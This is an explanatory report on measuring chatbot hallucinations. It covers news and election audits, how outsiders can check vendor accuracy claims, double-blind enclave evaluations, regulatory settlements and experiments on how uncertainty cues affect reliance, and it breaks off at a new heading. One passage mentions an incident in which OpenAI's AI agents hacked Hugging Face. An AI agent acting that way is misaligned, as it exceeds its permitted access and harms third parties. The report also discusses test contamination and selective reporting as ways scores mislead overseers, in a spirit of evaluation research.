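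The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, covered far more questions about public services, but it tested models instead of apps. For its benchmark CitizenQuery-UK, ODI generated over 22,000 pairs of questions and answers from the government website gov.uk, on subjects such as benefits, tax and immigration. It used them to test 11 models on factuality, how often they declined to answer and how much they wrote. Small models could perform as well as big ones, but all the models declined to answer too rarely.

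The models were generally accurate, but they had what ODI calls a "long tail" of answers that were badly wrong. An average can hide this. For example, two models could each get 95% of the facts right on average across 100 answers. One might make a few small mistakes in every answer, while the other gets 90 answers entirely right and half the facts wrong in the remaining ten. If people asked the second model about benefit claims, one in ten would get a very bad answer, possibly with no sign that anything was wrong.

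The models' factual accuracy dropped when the researchers made them answer more concisely, so asking a chatbot to be brief is not a reliable way to avoid errors. ODI suggests that the models failed to prioritize gov.uk over other sources.

### Do chatbots leave people misinformed?

All these audits grade the chatbots' answers, but they do not measure what people believe after reading them or whether those people would have done better with a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the British government's AI Security Institute, tested both in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They also surveyed 2,499 people and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 British election.

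In the main experiment, 1,147 people in the United Kingdom rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and rated all the statements again. Changes in their ratings on the other two topics showed how much their answers would have changed without research.

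Doing research with a chatbot or a search engine made people believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount. In the study's statistical model, the effect of doing research was 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed it by 0.02. People using a chatbot finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for those using a search engine.

In further trials with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned.

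This is better evidence of whether chatbots misinform people than an audit is, because it compares chatbots with a realistic alternative. Search engines can also mislead, as Aslett and colleagues found with false news articles. However, the uncertainty around the figure of 0.02 runs from −0.09 to 0.13, which is wider than the range the researchers had set in advance as negligible. Chatbots could therefore have been slightly worse or slightly better than search.

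The experiment also covered only four widely discussed topics and left out the newest chatbots with built-in search. Search engines have also changed, and many now put an AI summary above their results. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* suggests that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated", but still advises people to check other sources.

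Chatbots also did better than search engines in a newer test. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) uses questions written by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

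Together with the audits, these results suggest that chatbots are fairly good at rejecting well-known falsehoods. In the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, no model endorsed the false or misleading claims in more than 4% of its English answers. Somebody has usually debunked such claims already, and the model may have learned the correction in training or be able to find it online. Chatbots do worse when a claim is too new for anyone to have checked, as in Full Fact's trial, or when the right answer has recently changed or differs from place to place. Users can therefore probably trust a chatbot more on whether a famous rumour is true than on the deadline to register in their own county.

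### Why the percentages differ so much

A false fact, a missing caveat and a weak source can harm a user in different ways. The headphone buyer who is told the wrong return period may lose the price of the headphones. If the answer is right but leaves out who pays the postage, the buyer may lose a few pounds. If it is right but links to an old forum thread, the buyer loses nothing this time but has no good way to check the answer.

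The audits combine these failings differently:

| Audit | Result | Missing information counts? | Poor sourcing counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC and EBU, any significant issue | 45% of answers | Yes | Yes |
| BBC and EBU, accuracy only | 20% of answers | No | No |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, any fault, in English | 29% of answers | Yes | No |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, outdated or wrong, in English | 12% of answers | No | No |
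| Stanford HAI, wrong choice | 12% of answers | No | No |

For someone who wants to know how often a chatbot gets facts badly wrong, the 20% and 12% figures are more relevant than the headline figures of 45% and 29%. The last two rows match only by coincidence, since one test covered voting rules and the other covered details in that day's news.

An audit's figure can also be close to a vendor's without confirming it. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reported that 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers contained a major error. The broadcasters tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-4o by default, and found a significant accuracy issue in between 18% and 22% of its answers. But OpenAI used a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations and an AI grader, while the broadcasters asked only about news and had journalists mark the answers. The journalists' accuracy rating also covered misquotation. If ChatGPT makes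 more errors on news than on other subjects, the similar figures would mean that the journalists were more lenient than OpenAI's grader.

Most audits also count faulty answers, so their results are not comparable with a vendor's claim-level rate.

### Are the apps getting better?

The BBC has run its test twice, about six months apart. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* describes the first round, in December 2024, when 45 BBC journalists assessed answers to 100 news questions. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers in that round to 37% of the BBC's 237 answers in the second. A fall that large is very unlikely to be chance. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

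The two rounds are only roughly comparable because the questions changed and the BBC switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity to free ones. If paid versions give better answers, the real improvement was larger than the measured one. ChatGPT's sourcing improved even though the app ran on GPT-4o in both rounds. OpenAI may have improved the app's search or updated the model without renaming it.

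A NewsGuard study cited by the BBC and EBU found the opposite trend. The share of news questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, while the rate of false information nearly doubled. A chatbot can get better at using its sources and still give more false answers if it also attempts questions it used to refuse.

No repeat of the international study seems to have appeared in 2026. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure.

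By then, the figure was a poor guide to current apps. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the broadcasters published their results in October 2025. The election study was also out of date when it was published in September 2026, because it had tested GPT-5.5 in June and OpenAI had since released GPT-5.6.

The same kinds of error have continued as newer models replaced older ones. Outdated answers were common in the broadcasters' test in mid-2025, and they appeared again in the American election study a year later and in Full Fact's report that autumn. The three tests used different questions and different models, so they don't show whether outdated answers have become rarer.

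Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the next year, which could show the trend more clearly if it keeps asking the same questions. But it has published the 22 questions and its own model answers, and a chatbot that searches the web may find them. In the charity's earlier trial, several chatbots corrected themselves by citing its articles. If scores on these questions rise, Full Fact will need to try similar, unpublished questions to find out whether the chatbots have improved more generally.

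## Can anyone outside the company check its claim?

An outsider can check a figure such as OpenAI's 52.5% reduction in false claims for GPT-5.5 Instant by rerunning the company's own test or by running a similar test with other questions. Otherwise, they have to take the figure on trust.

| Level of checking | What the outsider needs | What agreement would show |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same test | The company's prompts, grader and settings, and both models | The company reported its results correctly |
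| Running a similar test | Other prompts and another grader, and both models | The improvement is not limited to the company's prompts |
| Taking the figure on trust | Nothing | There is no second result to compare |

Rerunning a company's test catches a miscount or an invented figure, but it repeats any bias in the test, such as prompts that favour the new model. A similar test with prompts from another source can reveal that bias, but it can't confirm the exact figure. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated less than GPT-5 Thinking, which made OpenAI's claim of progress more believable but didn't confirm any of its percentages.

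### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-5.5 Instant

The system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, dated 4 May 2026, describes the hallucination test in about a page. An outsider who wanted to repeat the test would have some of what they need:

| Ingredient | What OpenAI discloses | What the outsider lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The three types: factuality-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes | The prompts, and how OpenAI picked them |
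| Grader | An AI model with web access | Its name, its instructions and how often it is wrong |
| Settings | ChatGPT runs the model at low reasoning effort | Whether the hallucination test did too, and whether search was on |
| Sample size | Nothing in the text | The number of prompts, answers and claims |
| Margin of error | Nothing in the text, which refers to a chart of results | A stated range for the 52.5% |
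| Older model | GPT-5.3 Instant, in its latest version at the time | The exact version |

Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how precise the 52.5% figure is without the sample size. Suppose each model made 2,000 claims, and 200 of the old model's were false compared with 95 of the new model's. The reduction would be 52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 62%. With 20,000 claims from each model at the same error rates, the interval would be about 49% to 56%. Errors in the same answer often occur together, so the real intervals would be wider.

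The same card discloses much more about health. For HealthBench, it lists each model's raw score, average answer length and adjusted score. It also gives the size of the adjustment, 2.99 points for every 500 characters above or below 2,000, so readers can redo this step. GPT-5.5 Instant had a raw score of 50.9, with answers averaging 1,922 characters. Being 78 characters under 2,000 adds about 0.5 points, which gives the published 51.4. For its tests of disallowed content, such as hate speech, OpenAI marks the statistically significant changes and names the test it used. In the text on hallucinations, it only calls the improvements "significant", which may not be meant in the statistical sense.

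While both models were available, an outsider could have run a similar test by writing difficult medical, legal and financial questions and checking whether GPT-5.5 Instant made fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant, but readers have to take the 52.5% figure itself on trust.

### Why the test is hard to repeat

OpenAI has a good reason not to publish its users' conversations. A question about a rare illness could identify the user, even without a name, if it mentions their job and town. OpenAI says it removes identifying details and follows its privacy policy when it uses conversations to estimate rates of disallowed content, which is a much more limited use than publishing them.

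Even if every user agreed to publication, the conversations would soon become less useful as a test. Later models could learn the answers in training, which would raise their scores without any general improvement. Suppose a model gets 40% of the questions in a public test wrong. Its successor is no better, except that it has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions. Its error rate on the test falls to 28%, and the company could truthfully announce 30% fewer errors on that test.

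Leaks of this kind seem to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that tested 31 models on mathematical problems, and interprets it as strong evidence that test data had leaked into roughly half of them. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that leaked questions inflate scores, and that the inflation grows with the amount leaked and the size of the model.

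Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in a test. After OpenAI published SimpleQA, researchers at Google found wrong answers in its answer key, repeated questions and an uneven choice of topics. They made a corrected set of 1,000 questions, called SimpleQA Verified. OpenAI's private prompt sets could have similar faults. The company could at least publish the number of prompts on each topic and a few artificial examples, which would help outsiders write similar tests without exposing anyone's conversations.

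Models also change faster than outsiders can test them. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, updated it in June and began replacing it in ChatGPT on 6 August. Different models can also share a name, so two researchers who tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" that month could have tested different ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), people chatting with GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT got a new version on 6 August, while those using it in the coding tool Codex stayed on July's version.

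The error reductions reported in two cards can be combined only if both tests counted errors in the same way and used the same prompts, grader and version of GPT-5.5 Instant. In that case, if GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol made 60% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant, Sol would make 81% fewer than GPT-5.3 Instant. In the August card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because graders, datasets and other details change. The warning appears in the section on disallowed content, but the same details can change in a hallucination test.

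Outsiders also can't easily recreate the conditions of OpenAI's tests. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says its results come from "an offline setting" unless it notes otherwise, so they don't come from the live app. If an outsider gets a different result, the company can blame the difference in conditions, as OpenAI did when Full Fact tested its model through an API. That explanation may be right, but outsiders can't check it without the company's settings.

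### A claim that outsiders did check

In 2023 and 2024, companies sold AI research tools to lawyers with much stronger promises than OpenAI makes. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The tools search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model, which writes the answer.

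Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these promises. The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, put together 202 legal questions:

- 80 general questions, including some from practice bar exams
- 70 questions about law that differs between courts or has recently changed
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions with a false premise

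The researchers registered the questions publicly before running the test, so they couldn't drop the ones that made the tools look good. They then pasted each question into the tools by hand. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database.

Lawyers often need a source as well as an answer, so the researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and answers without sources as incomplete. People with legal training graded every answer. Another grader, who hadn't seen the original grades, regraded 48 of the answers and gave the same grade to 85.4% of them.

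| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | About 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | About 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so the companies' method helped. But their claims were much too strong. With 202 questions, the margin of error on a rate of 17% is about five percentage points, so even the best tools' hallucination rates were far above zero.

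Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it gave so few complete answers. Of its complete answers, about 46% contained a hallucination, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. It searches only articles written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, so it often had no relevant material to use.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for errors. At Lexis+ AI's error rate per word, about 31% of Westlaw's complete answers would have contained a hallucination. The actual figure was 44%, so length explains only part of the gap.

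The companies' claims depended partly on what they meant by a hallucination. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named and linked to a real case whose opinion was written by another judge. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense that the case existed, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would have been badly misled. At Thomson Reuters, one executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and laws, while another used it for any plausible but false response.

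When LexisNexis released a second version of the tool, it defended its claim in the narrow sense, saying that "our promise is not perfection", only that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's AI tool three times and allowed it only after they published their first results. Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, which they had already tested, but gave about twice as many accurate answers.

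These rates are now more than two years old. LexisNexis released its second version after Magesh and colleagues had finished testing the first, so they say their results don't apply to it. Many of the questions also probed known weaknesses, such as overturned cases, so even at the time the rates didn't show how often lawyers got wrong answers in their daily work.

The researchers could check these claims without the companies' data because the claims were absolute. A promise of no hallucinations applies to any reasonable legal question, so a few clear failures disprove it. A company takes much less risk by claiming 52.5% fewer errors than another model on private prompts, because results on other questions can't directly contradict that claim.

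### Testing a model without seeing the questions

Even an independent tester with good private questions normally has to reveal them to the company. Questions sent through the company's API arrive in readable form, and the company could train on them, even by accident. The tester could keep the questions private if the company handed over the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training, but companies rarely do this because the weights are very valuable.

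In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of what it calls a double-blind evaluation, in which neither side reveals its secrets to the other. Its partners included AVERI, a non-profit auditor, and OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinates the test. AVERI supplied questions from a reserve that had never been given to any model. Google supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model.

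The test ran inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory. The chips also produce a signed fingerprint of the software that is running, so that each side can check it before sending anything. Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure in seven steps:

1. The company gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The tester gathers the questions and the code for the test.
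2. One of them starts the enclave on a cloud computer. Whoever does so can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
3. Both check the signed fingerprint of the enclave's software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the questions to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its secret material and its code. It can black out parts of the code, and a program checks that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
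6. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed should get them.

The aim is that each side sees only what it needs:

| | Contributed | Could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model's weights and the code to run it | The questions and the model's answers |
| AVERI | The questions | The model's weights |

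AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff graded them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, a government body, ran a second evaluation of the same model with its own private questions.

Neither evaluation measured hallucinations. AVERI's questions tested whether the model would help with weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime and similar harms, and Singapore's tested whether it would produce content that is harmful in that country. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that nobody published a safety score. The pilot showed that the method can work with a real company's model and a secret test. An earlier trial in 2024 had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset.

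The protection was also weaker than the full design would provide. Google's model relied on proprietary code that would have taken too long to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect or restrict all of it. Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint of the software, so AVERI had to trust Google at that step. An enclave protects its contents as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together to break in, and in this pilot the cloud provider belonged to the same company as the model. These weaknesses matter less for preventing accidental leaks than for preventing deliberate cheating.

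*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), from Google DeepMind, says double-blind evaluation will matter most for highly sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity. The method could also help test factual accuracy, because a tester could keep thousands of medical and legal questions secret and reuse them on each new model without worrying that the answers had leaked.

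But it would be hard to test an assistant with web search this way. A search sends words from the question out of the enclave, which the restrictions on the code are meant to prevent. The tester might have to give the model stored copies of some web pages instead, which would make the result weaker evidence of how the live app performs. The tester also can't see the weights, so they have to trust that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses.

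A double-blind test would not confirm the 52.5% figure either, because OpenAI holds the prompts behind it. In principle, OpenAI could put its prompts and both models into an enclave and let an outsider supply the grading code and receive only the totals. The outsider could then confirm the calculation, but would still have to trust OpenAI's choice of prompts.

The chipmaker Nvidia measured the extra computing at under 5%. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is legal agreements and code review. The pilot needed only one graphics chip, but much larger models will need many connected ones.

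### Partly public tests and auditors

A simpler remedy is to publish some of a test's questions and keep the rest hidden. Outsiders can use the public questions to see what the test is like and check the grading, while the hidden ones show whether answers have leaked. Suppose earlier models did equally well on both parts, but a new model gets 10% of the public questions wrong and 16% of the hidden ones. The company has probably trained it on the public questions, whether deliberately or not. Scores on the two parts of AA-Omniscience hardly differ, so there is little sign that models have been trained on its public questions.

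Most testers send their hidden questions through the company's API, so the company can see them. Artificial Analysis uses anonymous accounts, which hide the tester's identity but not the questions. MLCommons, the industry group whose questions AVERI used, keeps reserve questions so that it can replace old ones. Replacing questions limits the damage from a leak but makes scores from before and after the change harder to compare.

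Keeping a test's questions secret protects them from leaks, but the test can still be a poor one. MLCommons warns that the questions in its AILuminate safety test are not real user prompts, and that results vary considerably because of the choice of questions and errors by the automatic graders.

Companies can also choose which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which an AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published the best score. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point, the highest score will be about two points too high on average. Hidden questions don't prevent this, but registering the test in advance would, provided the company also has to publish every result.

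An auditor with access to the company's records could check much more than an outside tester, and the company wouldn't have to publish any conversations. For the 52.5% claim, the auditor could count the prompts, see how OpenAI chose them and ask whether it had run other, unpublished tests. They could also check the grader. If they took 300 random claims that the grader had marked correct and found that all of them were true, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such claims were false. They would then do the same for the older model, and check a sample of the claims marked wrong.

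AVERI wants to make such audits normal, although it focuses on safety and security rather than everyday accuracy. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance, and *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* explains that they rise with the auditor's access to the company. A reader who sees that a company passed an audit would therefore also need to know its level of assurance.

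Auditors depend on the companies for access and often for money. AVERI doesn't accept cash from leading AI companies or their executives, but it accepts free use of models from several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Brundage has suggested that the industry could pay into a shared fund, or that companies could pay for audits without choosing the auditor.

Companies can also limit what an auditor examines. In 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its AI agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face. They studied roughly 1,300 transcripts, but MINT Research reports that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. A company could similarly let an auditor of a hallucination claim check the grading but not the choice of prompts.

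### Pieces Technologies and its hallucination rate

Regulators can demand evidence that companies don't show to researchers. In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major hospitals in Texas had been giving the company patients' data in real time.

Pieces advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would have needed to know what "critical" and "severe" meant to tell the claims apart.

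Rates that low are also very hard to prove. By the rule of three, someone would have to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucination to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. An automatic grader could do it faster, but the result would be reliable only if the grader almost never missed a severe error.

The attorney general's office said its investigation found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and, as Healthcare Dive reports, maintained that its error rate was accurate. The company paid no penalty. Because the case was settled, no court decided who was right, and the public still doesn't know the real rate.

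Under settlement terms quoted by the law firm Troutman (2024), Pieces must explain what any accuracy figure in its advertising means and how it calculated that figure. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the figure. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. Texas law treats a breach of the agreement as initial evidence that the company has broken the state's consumer protection law, which makes a later case easier to bring.

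The agreement binds only Pieces, but it's a useful standard for other companies' claims. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant would meet part of it. In the card, OpenAI explains that it measured false claims and answers with at least one factual error, and describes the prompts and the grader in general terms. It's less clear whether that counts as disclosing the method, since a reader can't tell how the grader divided answers into claims or how many it checked. Even with a full description of the method, an outsider couldn't redo the calculation without the data.

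### Workado and the evidence behind a claim

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national law against deceptive advertising, challenged an accuracy claim by Workado. The company advertised its tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text as 98% accurate. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the agency alleges that the model behind the tool could reliably classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing text. In tests on non-academic text, the tool was right about 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

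The mistake is relevant to chatbots and hallucinations, though the case involved neither. A figure from one kind of text gave very little information about another. Similarly, a low error rate on biographies of famous people would be poor support for an advertisement that an assistant gives accurate tax advice.

The FTC alleged that the 98% claim was false, misleading or unsupported when Workado made it. A company can therefore get into trouble for a figure it had no good evidence for, even if the agency doesn't prove the true figure. In August 2025, the FTC gave final approval to an order that forbids Workado from making claims about how well its AI detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. The proposed version specified that the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and recency to support the claim. The recency requirement would be demanding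 for AI companies because they change their models so often.

The FTC's description of the proposed order also sets out who would see the evidence:

- Workado must keep the evidence behind its claims.
- Within a day of making a claim, it must post a statement on its website describing that evidence.
- It must give the FTC whatever information the agency needs to check that it is complying.

Customers would get a description, while the FTC could ask for the underlying documents. The FTC says each violation of a final order can cost a company up to $53,088.

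The order applies only to Workado, but the FTC based its complaint on the general ban on deceptive practices, which also covers other companies' advertising. It's less clear how much evidence a hallucination claim would need. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says the standards for claims about AI performance are still developing and will probably require information about how a company tested and trained its model.

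### Audit laws and public figures

Newer rules give outsiders more access to AI companies, but they don't necessarily help anyone check an advertised hallucination figure. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require developers of the most advanced models to pay for independent audits and publish summaries if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These audits will check whether the companies comply with the law's transparency and safety duties, so a company could pass one without the auditor looking at its hallucination figures.

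MINT Research notes that companies that have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Such an evaluator could be well placed to test a model's accuracy. But giving evaluators access doesn't mean the public will see what they find. In the double-blind pilot, AVERI's findings went only to Google.

These arrangements leave different people with different parts of the evidence:

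| Arrangement | What the company must provide | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces settlement | The meaning of an advertised figure and how the company calculated it, or an auditor's support for it | Customers and readers of the advertisement |
| Workado order, as proposed | Reliable evidence for each claim, with a public description | The FTC can demand the evidence; the public gets the description |
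| Illinois law, from 2028 | An independent audit of compliance | The public gets a summary |
| EU Code of Practice | Access, information and time for testing | Qualified independent evaluators |

A company that advertises fewer hallucinations could satisfy the first two standards without publishing its prompts. It could report the old and new error rates, the number of answers and claims, the margin of error, the settings and the grader's own error rate, and let an auditor inspect the rest. OpenAI must already have most of these details, or could easily calculate them from its results, and none would reveal anything about a user.

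## What helps people trust the right answers?

Making people distrust every answer easily stops them accepting wrong ones, but it also makes them reject right ones. Suppose an assistant gets 95 of 100 answers right. If a warning makes people reject one right answer in twenty, it has to stop them accepting nearly all five wrong ones, or they will make more mistakes than they did without it. Most of the experiments below used an AI that was right only half the time, which gave the researchers plenty of wrong answers to study. With so many wrong answers, any remedy that makes people more cautious looks better, so some of the results look different for an assistant that is usually right.

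### Saying "I'm not sure"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of what happens when an AI expresses doubt. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that got half the questions wrong. For one group, half of the AI's answers contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people whose AI never expressed doubt. People with no AI, who mostly searched the web, got 74.2% right. Impersonal wording ("There is uncertainty, but it seems") had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

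The researchers attached the phrases regardless of whether the answer was right, so the doubt carried no information. It still changed what people did:

| Phrase | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no doubt stated | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, doubt stated | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, no doubt stated | 94.8% | 32.8% |
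| Impersonal group, doubt stated | 83.1% | 48.0% |

In the first-person group, stating doubt lost 3 points on right answers and gained 8.4 on wrong ones. By these rough estimates, doubt stated at random helps only if the AI is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. For the impersonal phrase, the AI would have to be wrong over 40% of the time. An assistant that is right 95% of the time would do more harm than good by hedging at random. Hearing an AI admit doubt now and then may also make people more careful with all its answers, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

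Wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Wording that conveys too much or too little confidence can therefore lead people to trust wrong answers or reject right ones.

### When a confidence figure is worth having

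A model's stated confidence is calibrated if, of all the answers it calls 80% certain, about 80% are right. Calibration alone is not enough to help a user decide what to check. Take three invented assistants that each get 5 of 100 answers wrong, and a user with time to check 20 answers:

| Assistant | What it states | Calibrated? | Errors the user catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% on 80 answers (1 wrong), 80% on 20 answers (4 wrong) | Yes | 4 |
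| B | 95% on every answer | Yes | 1 on average |
| C | 99% on every answer | No | 1 on average |

Assistant B accurately conveys its average reliability but doesn't show the user which answers to check. Assistant C doesn't show this either, and it also makes checking seem pointless.

There is little evidence on how closely today's assistants resemble A. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang say in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) that current methods of estimating a model's uncertainty are often overconfident even when the answer is wrong, but their own experiment used GPT-4o mini, an old, small model. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities contained useful information that the default wording left out. The nearest recent measurement is AA-Omniscience, on which Google's newest models were far more likely than Anthropic's to abstain when they didn't have the right answer.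 The test doesn't measure hedged wording, but its results suggest that users can't assume all assistants admit ignorance equally often.

People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

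The same researchers, several of whom worked at Meta, then showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong version of the drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. A high-confidence indicator raised accuracy ratings by 0.15 points on a five-point scale compared with a low-confidence one. Whether the answer was right made almost exactly the same difference. The indicators affected ratings of right and wrong answers about equally, so they would help only if the company made them match how likely each answer was to be right. Participants did not have to act on the answers, so the experiment measured trust and not reliance.

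Marking the doubtful parts of an answer has had disappointing results so far, though it seems more useful than giving a single figure. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, with AI answers that were right half the time. One group saw the answers with uncertain words shaded red. They agreed with the AI on 73.0% of questions, compared with 67.4% for people who saw plain answers, but they were no more accurate. They must have accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Perhaps the shading led them to trust the unshaded words too much.

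Another group saw a diagram of the reasoning with a percentage on each step. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for plain answers, and also searched the web less. Their accuracy did not change either. Checking less would be a benefit if the percentages were reliable, but it is a risk if the model is overconfident.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested two things most assistants already provide. They gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The last two columns below show how many final answers would be right with an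 AI that is right half the time, as in the experiment, and with one that is right 95% of the time, if people behaved the same way:

| Answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers right, 50% AI | Final answers right, 95% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 71.3% |
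| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 77.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources were the only addition that raised acceptance of right answers and clearly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. With Theta's low accuracy, sources alone did slightly better than sources with an explanation. For an AI that is usually right, sources with an explanation do better, because people lose more by rejecting right answers than they gain by catching the few wrong ones.

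The links were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of an assistant's links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the claim. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them. That difference may exist simply because more careful people click more.

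Contradictions inside a wrong answer helped some people reject it. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil at roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. There were only three such questions, so something else about them may explain part of the gap. Checking whether an answer's own numbers add up takes little effort, but most people in this experiment either didn't notice the contradictions or didn't mind them.

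### Making people think first

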